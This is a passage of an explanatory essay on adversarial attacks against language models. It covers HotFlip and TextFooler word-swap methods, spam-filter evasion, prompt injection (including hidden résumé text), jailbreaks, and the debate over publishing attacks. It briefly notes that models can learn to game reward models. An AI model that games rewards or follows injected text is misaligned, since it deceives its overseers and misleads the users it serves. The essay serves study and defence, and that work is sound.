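# Adversarial attacks on language models: what they teach, what they improve and how they can be misused

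## What adversarial text is and how it is generated

An adversarial attack on a language model is an attempt to make the model fail through the text it receives. The target may be a classifier, which gives each text a label (spam or wanted mail, positive or negative review), or a generative model, which writes a reply. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack program changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although most readers would say the actor did equally well in both.

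The changed sentence is called an adversarial example, and the word swap is called the perturbation. Work on such attacks is part of a wider field, adversarial machine learning, which also covers images, sound and malware. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers in the field on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

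### A formal definition

Take a classifier f and a text x that f labels correctly. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example for x if it meets three conditions:

- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's label changes.
- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures how far apart two texts are and ε is the largest distance the attacker may use.
- c(x′) = c(x), where c is the correct label, the one a careful human reader would give.

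The distance d can be the number of changed characters or words, or it can come from a second model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) instead requires a similarity of at least ε, which is an equivalent limit. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance.

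A program can check whether the model's label changed and whether the text stayed within the limit. It can't check whether the correct label stayed the same, because that depends on human judgement. Attackers therefore choose d and ε hoping that any text within the limit will keep its correct label, but sometimes it doesn't. Some writers also use "adversarial example" more broadly, to include inputs written from scratch to fool a model. Those inputs have no x to stay close to, which matters later for chat models.

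### Why text is harder to alter than an image

Researchers first demonstrated this weakness in neural networks in 2013, using images. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can add a tiny amount to every pixel. In the example on TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a classifier labels a photograph of a pig correctly, then labels it an airliner after such a change, though a person can't tell the two pictures apart.

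Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. No word is 1% of the way from "good" to "great". A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can add noise to those numbers. But the result usually matches no word in the language, so nobody could type it into a real system. TextAttack notes that two texts are truly indistinguishable only if they are identical.

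Researchers accept adversarial text that is only similar to the original, in either appearance or meaning. Some attacks aim to keep the text looking almost the same by adding a few typos, while others aim to preserve its meaning by using synonyms or a paraphrase. A spellchecker can undo many of the typos, but it won't catch synonyms because they are spelled correctly.

The other difficulty is that changing a single word can change the correct answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of changing "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie", where a classifier is right to change its label. Whether a swap is harmless also depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" does not affect a sentence's sentiment, but it can change the answer when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running"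 follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not, since the kid may be a boy.

### From spam filters to neural networks

People attacked text classifiers well before neural networks became common, because spammers had a financial reason to do so. In the early 2000s many mail filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. In simplified form, the filter adds up the following quantity over all the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero:

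log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | wanted mail) ]

Words that are more common in spam raise the total, and words that are more common in wanted mail lower it. Graham (2003) therefore observed in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can get past such a filter by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. For example, a word that is ten times as common in wanted mail contributes about −2.3, so adding two such words to a message that scores +4 lowers its total to about −0.6, and the message gets through with its full sales pitch.

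In January 2003, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source mail filter POPFile, said in *The Spammer's Compendium* that spammers seemed to have noticed programs like his and begun to respond. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on one of his talks at MIT, lists spellings such as "V1agra", which most people can read but a basic word filter might miss. The filters were still mostly working at the time, and Paul Graham reported a filtering rate of over 99.7% for his own.

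At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Graham-Cumming presented a more systematic method. According to the BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times and added a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, so that one machine-learning system gradually learned which extra words worked against another, based only on what the other let in.

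It found odd words, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A February 2004 post in *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a Python mailing list, suggests that Graham-Cumming may once have attended a conference there. Only a filter trained on his own mail would treat such words as signs of legitimate mail, which the post gives as a reason why personal filters are hard to beat. The post also describes a simpler trick, in which the spammer replies to something the victim wrote on a public mailing list and keeps the original text, which almost certainly contains words that the victim's filter associates with legitimate mail.

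Academic work on attacking simple spam classifiers followed in 2004 and 2005. After the image results of 2013, researchers turned to neural models of text. In 2017 one group found that adding spaces or dots between letters could drastically change a comment's score on Perspective, Google's tool for rating how toxic comments are. HotFlip came out the same year. By 2019 the targets included BERT, which its developers had trained on a large body of general text and others could adapt to their own tasks.

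### Threat models

Whether an attack is a real danger depends on who could carry it out. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that a model is "vulnerable" or "robust" means little.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers along these lines. For predictive AI, the NIST name for systems such as classifiers, they distinguish three goals: stopping others from using the system (an availability breakdown), making it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation), and extracting private information from it (a privacy compromise). They also classify attacks by stage. Poisoning attacks happen during training, for example when someone slips false examples into the training data. Evasion attacks alter the inputs after training. In these terms, the adversarial examples defined above are evasion attacks that cause an integrity violation.

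On knowledge, the taxonomy runs from white-box to black-box:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and its training data. In practice access to the model's parameters is often enough.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and can only send it inputs and look at the outputs.
- Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

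Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong and say that the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst possible attacker. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. That seems right for a model behind a company's website, but less so for a model whose developer has published the parameters, because anyone can download and inspect it.

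Black-box attacks also differ in how much information they need from the classifier. Graham-Cumming's evil filter needed only feedback on whether a message got through. Many later attacks also need the classifier's confidence score, so in their original form they would not work against a service that returns only a label.

### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks on text models, each with its own code and often its own test data, so the attacks were hard to compare fairly. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software library that splits every attack into four parts. The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded. The transformation produces candidate changes to the text. The constraints reject candidates that change too much, and the search method determines which candidates to try and in what order.

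The search method matters because an attacker cannot try every possible text. If a sentence has 20 words and each word has 50 possible substitutes, there are 51²⁰ versions of the sentence, which is more than 10³⁴.

Morris and colleagues broke 16 published attacks into these parts. Four of them show how much the parts can vary. DeepWordBug makes typos, and Morpheus attacks translation systems by changing the inflection of words, such as a verb's tense. The next pages cover the other two.

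| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | Any wrong label | Swap a word, guided by the gradient | Similar embedding, same part of speech, limited number of words | Beam search |
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Swap a word for a near-synonym | Similar embedding, same part of speech, similar sentence meaning | Greedy, most important words first |
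| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Small number of character edits | Greedy, most important words first |
| Morpheus | Translation as far as possible from the reference | Change a word's inflection | None beyond a ban on replacing words like "the" | Greedy |

Many attacks share components. Eight of the 16 use the same search method, which ranks the words by importance and goes through them in that order, and six draw their substitutes from the same kind of synonym-tuned embeddings. The components are also interchangeable, so a researcher can turn TextFooler from an attack on classifiers into an attack on translation systems by writing only a new goal function, such as one that requires every word of the output to change.

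The library also standardises how researchers measure an attack's success. In an example from its documentation, DeepWordBug attacks a movie-review classifier on 200 reviews. The program skips the 43 reviews that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The attack succeeds on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still labels 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 14.5%. Papers sometimes report one number and sometimes the other, and the two are not directly comparable.

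### HotFlip: using the gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it mainly for classifiers that read text character by character, but the idea is easier to follow with whole words.

A neural network's loss is a number that is high when the model's output is wrong and low when it is right. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters. HotFlip keeps the parameters fixed and changes the text to raise the loss. It computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input, and uses it to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. This is faster than running the model on each swap.

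In the original paper each character or word is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. To replace a with b means to take away the 1 at a and put a 1 at b. The estimated change in loss is then

∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for a and b at that position in the text. Most models immediately turn the one-hot vector into an embedding e. By the chain rule, each of the two derivatives equals the gradient g with respect to the embedding, multiplied by the embedding of the word concerned. So one can write the same estimate as

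estimated change in loss = g · (e_b − e_a)

As a toy example with two-dimensional embeddings, suppose a review contains the word "good", whose embedding is (1.0, 0.2), and the gradient at that position is (0.5, −1.0). The attacker considers two replacements, "fine" at (0.8, −0.4) and "decent" at (1.2, 0.5).

For "fine", the difference from "good" is (−0.2, −0.6). Multiplying by the gradient gives 0.5 × (−0.2) + (−1.0) × (−0.6) = −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5.

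For "decent", the difference is (0.2, 0.3), which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × 0.3 = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

The attack picks "fine" because that swap should raise the loss, whereas "decent" should lower it and make the classifier more confident in the right answer.

These numbers are only estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and replacing a word is a larger change. The attacker still has to run the model on the new sentence to see whether the label has changed, and try another swap if it hasn't. HotFlip looks for good combinations of swaps with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts at every step and extends each of them. It recomputes the gradient after each change because the best next swap depends on the swaps already made.

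HotFlip needs far fewer passes through the model than trying every change at every stage. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and up to five changes, it needs about 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes to compute gradients. Trying every change would take about 700,000 forward passes. HotFlip's speed also makes it practical to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to resist them.

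Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the character version on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The classifier put a story about the mood in Soweto under "World" with 57% confidence. When one letter was changed, turning "mood" into "mooP", it chose "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters in a text, it made the classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles.

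This happens partly because such a model builds a word's representation from its letters, so a typo can move that representation close to that of an unrelated word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", its nearest neighbours in the model became "moral" and "coral".

Attacks that swap whole words need stricter rules, because a swap such as "good" for "bad" changes the meaning of the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. They also did not swap common function words. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses the same method to generate training data for dialogue systems,FORMULATES the word version as an optimisation problem in which the chosen swap has the largest estimated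 increase in loss, subject to a minimum similarity and a matching part of speech.

The exact similarity threshold can determine whether an attack exists. In the toy example, the cosine similarity between "good" and "fine" is about 0.79. A minimum of 0.7 allows "fine", but a minimum of 0.8 excludes it and leaves only "decent", which makes the attack worse.

### TextFooler: ranking words and trying synonyms

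Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack needs no gradient. It assumes a black-box setting, where the attacker can't see the classifier's architecture, parameters or training data, but can send it texts and get back a label and a confidence score. It first finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, then replaces them one at a time.

To find the important words, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence in the original label Y drops:

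importance of word w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If the deletion changes the label, the formula also adds the increase in confidence in the new label. For example, if a classifier is 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" is positive, and 97% confident without "performance", that word scores 0.02. If removing "perfect" lowers its confidence in "positive" to 40% and raises its confidence in "negative" from 1% to 60%, "perfect" scores 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18, so the attack starts with that word. All of these confidence figures except the 99% are made up for illustration. TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

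For each important word, the attack then goes through these steps:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. The embeddings come from earlier work that adjusted them specifically to bring synonyms together. In ordinary embeddings, opposites such as "good" and "bad" often end up close to each other because they occur in similar sentences.
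2. It throws out candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to score how similar the new sentence is to the old one. Candidates below a set threshold drop out.
4. It sends the surviving sentences to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops.
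5. If none of them does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence the most and moves on to the next word on the list.

In one of the resulting pairs, the original movie review reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier gave the review the opposite label.

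Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short movie reviews, with about 17% of the words changed, and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. IMDB movie reviews, which averaged 215 words, each took a modest 1,134 queries to BERT, or about five per word.

When the researchers chose words at random instead of ranking them, and kept everything else the same, BERT still got 68.3% of the short reviews right, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the ranking. Removing the check on sentence meaning lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, but the altered sentences drifted further from the originals. An attacker, or a researcher who wants an impressive number, can raise the success rate by loosening the constraints.

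Under their strict rules, and with only one or two swaps per text, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a word-level movie-review classifier on just 2% of the texts it had labelled correctly. Against a similar classifier, also on short movie reviews, TextFooler reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8%, a success rate of about 96%. TextFooler's higher success rate is probably mostly due to changing around three words in a 20-word review and accepting looser synonyms, rather than to its lack of access to the model's internals.

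An attacker who can't query the target much, or at all, can also build the adversarial text against a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. Jin and colleagues found that this works only sometimes. On IMDB reviews, BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the texts that had fooled a simpler network. Transfer was stronger on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the model InferSent got only 49.4% right of the texts that had fooled another model, ESIM.

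### Generative, retrieval and reward models

A generative model has no short list of labels, so the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) needs a replacement. For translation this is fairly simple, since the attacker can aim for an output that shares as little as possible with a correct translation. For chat models and the products built on them, the attacker usually wants the model to do something that its developer or user doesn't want.

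One method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all arrive as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish commands from material to work on. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularized the name that September.

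In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads for the user, so the user is the victim and may never see the text. For example, some job applicants have put white text on the white background of their résumés to get a better rating from screening software. This fits the formal definition well, because the résumé looks the same to a recruiter and the applicant is no more qualified, but the model's rating changes.

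Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. In an attack often called a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer anyway by changing the wording of the request or the text around it. The attack succeeds if the model complies. The usual limit on distance from an innocent original doesn't apply, but the altered request must still ask for the same thing. Jailbreaks can also be white-box or black-box. An attacker with the model's parameters can search with gradients, while one without them has to query the model and adjust the text.

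Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking because a jailbreak doesn't require text to pass for someone else's instruction. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses "prompt injection" more broadly. For generative AI, it adds misuse, which means getting around protections against harmful use, to the list of attackers' goals, and prompt injection is the only attack its index lists under misuse. The index also lists prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, so a statistic about "prompt injection" may refer to quite different attacks, depending on whose definition the writer follows.

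The same approach applies to models that give scores. A retrieval model scores how well a document matches a query. Search engines use these scores to select which documents to show, and chatbots use them to select which to read. An adversarial document gets a high score for a query although a human reader would find it no more relevant than before it was altered. If the attacker has the model's parameters, HotFlip works with few changes, because its estimate applies to any score that has a gradient.

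Developers use a reward model to score another model's answers during training and push that model towards answers that people prefer. Adversarial text in this case is an answer that earns a high reward although people would not judge it any better. Training searches for whatever raises the reward, so the model can learn to produce such answers even without a human attacker.

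## The main views on whether attack research does more good than harm

Attack research is dual use, which means that people can use work done for a legitimate purpose to cause harm. Anyone can read how HotFlip and TextFooler work, or download the TextAttack library and run TextFooler. A developer might use the library to find weaknesses in a classifier before releasing it, and a spammer might use it to get past the same classifier.

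Some researchers want to publish attacks openly. Others want the field to study different attacks, withhold some of its work, or publish only under conditions borrowed from cybersecurity. A person can hold more than one of these views, and much of the disagreement is about facts.

### Publish openly

Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, defends his habit of breaking other researchers' defences. He admits that he mostly does it because he enjoys puzzles, but he also argues that "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken". Put as premises, the case for openness is roughly this:

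1. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and other people can find it too.
2. Nobody can fix or avoid a flaw they don't know about.
3. A defence that has never faced a strong attack gives false assurance, because people rely on it without knowing whether it works.
4. Defenders gain more from a published attack than attackers do.

Researchers should look for flaws in language models and publish the ones they find. If a flaw can be fixed, they should first give the model's maker time to fix it.

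Carlini worked out how to copy part of a language model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. He told OpenAI, which rolled out a fix before he published the attack. A week after he published, someone who had discovered the attack independently published it too. Carlini argues that if he had kept quiet, the next person to find it might have used it for their own gain.

The worry about false assurance comes from work on defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied 13 defences recently published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13, and the defended models were much less accurate under attack than the developers had claimed.

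One of these defences gives each class its own detector, which rejects inputs that don't look like real members of that class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and expected it to withstand attack. But the developers' own test attack put effort into fooling detectors it didn't need to fool. An attack that concentrated on the one it did need to fool cut the system's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

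The mistake can be even simpler. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Carlini describes a defence from a top computer security conference that he broke by changing one character. Following the gradient in the usual direction made the model more accurate, so he reversed the direction. The model was 92% accurate on clean images and 5% accurate under this attack.

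Both examples involve image classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to text. A company that has tested its filter only against misspellings doesn't know how the filter will handle synonyms.

Carlini thinks the right time to publish an attack depends on whether anyone can patch the flaw. When he and his colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it. If a flaw has no patch, he prefers to publish at once. His example is Glaze, a tool that adds noise to artists' pictures so that AI models can't learn well from them. Once an artist has posted a picture, anyone can save a copy and wait for someone to discover how to remove the noise. A later version of Glaze can't protect that copy, so the longer researchers wait to publish, the more artists post pictures they wrongly believe are safe.

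This argument depends heavily on the claim that defenders gain more than attackers, which is also the hardest part to establish. The Glaze example supports it because artists who hear about the flaw can stop posting. It is less clear whether defenders gain more when people can't act on the warning.

### Change what researchers study

Many papers on defences assume that the attacker may make only small changes, often too small for a person to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call these problems "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. They point out that a real attacker may have more freedom. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to try to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will notice,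 but they won't mind because they want to see the fight.

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case about text. Someone posting an abusive message wants it to get past the filter and readers to understand it. It doesn't matter if readers notice the altered spelling. The writer usually finds out only whether the site accepted the message, and may know nothing about language processing.

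Their argument has these steps:

1. Research that promises better security should reflect what real attackers want, know and can do.
2. Real attackers often have no reason to hide their changes, and many use simple tricks.
3. Much of the research assumes hidden changes, and many text attacks, including TextFooler, also require confidence scores, hundreds of queries or a second language model.

Defences built against laboratory attacks may not stop real ones, and real attackers are unlikely to use many of the laboratory attacks. Security researchers should start from realistic attacks, and all researchers should state what their work is for.

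Researchers disagree about whether attacks must be hard to notice. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that a practical attack has to be both hard to notice and grammatically correct, because people and grammar checkers easily spot errors. Chen and colleagues agree that fluency helps in some cases, since a well-written spam email gets more of the responses its sender wants. But they consider it less important than getting through the filter and keeping the message's meaning, so an attacker who can't achieve all three will give up fluency first.

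The objection also applies only to research justified by its security benefits. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam and malware, which dealt with realistic attackers, and studies with other aims. Chen and colleagues distinguish four uses of adversarial text: revealing security problems, testing how models handle unusual inputs, explaining models' decisions, and providing extra training data. A synonym swap that no spammer would use can still help to test, explain or train a model.

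Attacks like TextFooler rely on confidence scores, which a real attacker may not have, but don't use the model's parameters, which a developer testing their own model does have. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that research on such attacks may have limited significance.

Neither paper is mainly about whether to publish attacks, but if real attackers rarely use laboratory attacks, publishing one probably does little direct harm, just as defending against it does little for security. Adversarial text could still be dangerous, because the simple tricks that Chen and colleagues imitated from real users also got past existing defences.

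They released the code for those tricks. A more realistic attack gives defenders a better test, but it may also be more useful to an attacker, so someone who wants more realistic research still has to decide how to publish it.

### Hold some work back

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions because people could use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics, also drawing on ideas from computer security, argued that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed access to one to prepare.

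Shevlane and Dafoe object to the assumption that what works for software also works for AI. Their reasoning is:

1. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because the maker can quickly write a patch and send it to everyone.
2. If there is no cheap and effective fix, publication helps defenders much less, while attackers can still use it.
3. AI research often exposes weaknesses that have no such fix.
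4. Some attackers can use published knowledge that they could not have discovered themselves.

Conclusion: AI researchers can't assume that publishing makes people safer, and should sometimes withhold all or part of their work.

Some people in this debate compare software with door locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete solution was to replace the master-key system, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly.

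When Shevlane and Dafoe say that AI weaknesses are hard to fix, they mainly mean weaknesses in society. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which is a useful habit that no software patch can change.

A classifier's trouble with synonyms is different because the weakness is in the model itself. The argument extends to adversarial text only if learned models also can't be patched, which is plausible. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but a classifier's response to a word depends on many parameters, and training it on one set of adversarial examples may leave it vulnerable to others. However, a company that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, which is far easier than changing locks around the world.

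When nobody can patch a flaw, Carlini says that delaying publication only exposes more people, while Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication can help attackers without helping defenders much. The disagreement partly depends on whether people can simply stop using the broken system, as artists can with Glaze, or need time to replace it, as a hotel does with its locks.

One of Carlini's own decisions fits this explanation. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment or withdraw them from the university. A fix was technically easy, but the people who had built the system had left long before. Students had to use the system and no other university was likely to copy it, so an early warning would have protected nobody, and he kept the flaw to himself for four years.

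Shevlane and Dafoe also answer the common argument that holding back is pointless because another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published even when all of them would prefer restraint. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" It still matters whether attackers would discover the method themselves. Another researcher published Carlini's model-copying attack a week after he did. By Shevlane and Dafoe's standard, this doesn't show that publication was harmless, although it does suggest that other people could have found the attack.

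They argue tentatively that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", so it may still help in many others. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as new knowledge and economic growth, which they say might outweigh the harm. A researcher can also hold back only part of the work, by describing a weakness without releasing a tool that exploits it.

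### Publish under conditions

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that people who attack language models should adopt the working habits of ethical hackers. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) Ethical hackers, or "white hats", look for flaws in order to get them fixed, usually with the permission of the system's owner. "Black hats" are criminals. "Gray hats" mean well but break into systems without permission, relying on their own sense of right and wrong.

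Lent and colleagues compare much current research on language models to gray-hat hacking. Their case for "white hat NLP" goes as follows:

1. Attack research can make language technology safer, so abandoning it would also have costs.
2. The research can also hurt people, and most researchers have neither a mandate from the organisations whose models they study nor direct accountability to the people a security failure would affect.
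3. Cybersecurity has faced this problem for a long time and has developed norms that reduce the harm.
4. Researchers can adapt those norms to language models.

Conclusion: researchers should continue to study and publish attacks, but follow the established ethical practices of both cybersecurity and NLP.

One such norm is harm minimisation. Before a study begins, researchers identify who could get hurt and design the work to protect them, for instance by removing personal details from a dataset, leaving some information out of the paper, or deciding not to do the study. Lent and colleagues describe a team that scanned Ukrainian infrastructure for weaknesses during the war with Russia. The team let people opt out, made sure the scans did not interrupt anyone's connection, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing.

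Another norm is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker of a system about a flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing. One reason is that attackers act quickly once a flaw is public. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Defenders have many other duties and can rarely move that fast, so it helps them to have a patch ready when the flaw is disclosed.

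Sometimes there is no maker to tell, for example because the company has closed. Researchers can then warn the public directly or tell only a trusted group, such as a computer emergency response team, which helps others deal with security problems.

Lent and colleagues examined 80 papers and found that neither harm minimisation nor coordinated disclosure was common. Whether wider use of these practices would help depends partly on whether norms from computer security can work for AI, which Shevlane and Dafoe doubt. Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one company controls the model and can change it. If an attack works on models from many developers, or on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, the researcher may not know whom to tell, and the people they tell may have no fix.

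### Where the views are compatible

Suppose a researcher finds that one email provider's spam filter accepts every message containing a certain rare word. Carlini, like anyone following coordinated disclosure, would tell the provider first and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument does not count against this, because the provider can fix the flaw quickly, as it could an ordinary software bug.

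Now suppose the researcher finds a method that defeats nearly every spam filter, and nobody knows how to stop it. Carlini's rule favours publishing at once, at least if email providers can switch to another protection. If they can't, Shevlane and Dafoe's argument favours keeping at least the code private. Someone following the norms that Lent and colleagues describe might first warn the largest providers or a trusted group. Gilmer and Chen and their colleagues would ask whether spammers would use the method at all, or already have an easier way past the filters.

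Open publication therefore differs little from publication under conditions whenever a fix exists. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences before submitting their paper, and then released the code for their attacks. After finding a cheap way to slip false images into training data, Carlini similarly warned the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks. He then published because other datasets could have the same weakness.

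The call for more realistic research is compatible with any of these policies because it mostly concerns which attacks to study. Holding back overlaps with publishing under conditions, since both allow a researcher to release some findings and withhold others. The sharpest conflict is between open publication and holding back, in cases where a flaw has no good fix and people can't easily stop using the system.

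### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values. Lent and colleagues discuss an invented case in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients respects their right to know about their own bodies, but it may frighten them about a problem that nobody can repair. Two people could agree on every fact of this case and still choose differently. For attacks on language models, though, many of the relevant facts are themselves in dispute:

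1. Do attacks teach us anything about models? If they show what a model has learned, they have a value that doesn't depend on stopping criminals. Laboratory attacks could then be worth publishing even if no real attacker would use them. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of security costs and benefits leaves this value out.

2. Do attacks lead to more robust models? The case for openness is stronger if developers can turn a published attack into lasting protection. If training on one attack does little against the next, a flaw in a language model looks more like a flaw in a lock.

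3. Do laboratory attacks resemble real ones? If they don't, research on them offers less security than it promises, and publishing them also gives criminals less help than people fear. The answer may vary between a subtle synonym swap and a crude misspelling.

4. How much damage could an attack do? Getting one advertisement past a spam filter costs very little, while a wrong decision about a patient or a loan could cost a great deal. Higher stakes strengthen the case for caution if publication mainly helps attackers, but they also make it more urgent to find and fix the flaw.

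5. Who gains from publication? One has to estimate the attacker uplift, meaning the harm that attackers can do because of a publication beyond what they could have done without it. If they already know the method, or would soon find it, the uplift is small. One then has to compare it with the harm that defenders prevent because of the same publication, which depends on whether they already knew about the flaw and can do anything about it.

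## What attacks reveal about language models

Researchers often attack a language model simply to find out how it works. Suppose someone changes "movie" to "film" in a review and a sentiment classifier switches from negative to positive. The reviewer's opinion hasn't changed, so the classifier must be responding to something else. As an argument:

1. A task determines which changes to a text should affect the answer.
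2. An attack makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, but the model's answer changes anyway.
3. The model therefore relies, at least in part, on something other than what the task requires.

If a change to the input should alter the answer but the model's answer stays the same, the model is ignoring something it needs. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) calls this fault overstability, and calls the opposite fault, where the answer changes when it should not, oversensitivity.

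An attack doesn't show that a model has learned something wrong if the change to the text should affect the answer. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for natural-sounding phrases that make a classifier label positive movie reviews as negative. With phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" at the start of each review, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to as low as 4%. But a person reading those phrases might also conclude that the reviewer hated the film, so the drop tells us little about what the classifier had wrongly learned.

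Even when the argument holds, it shows only that the model relies on something else. Finding out what that is takes more experiments. Three studies from 2017 to 2019 show how researchers have investigated this, though the systems they tested are now long out of date.

### Matching words instead of reading

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood language nearly as well as their scores suggested, since a system could also do well by looking for a sentence that shares words with the question.

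To test this, they added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" Their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", picked "Central Park" as a fake answer, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. If several versions remained, the program used the one that led to the model's worst answer.

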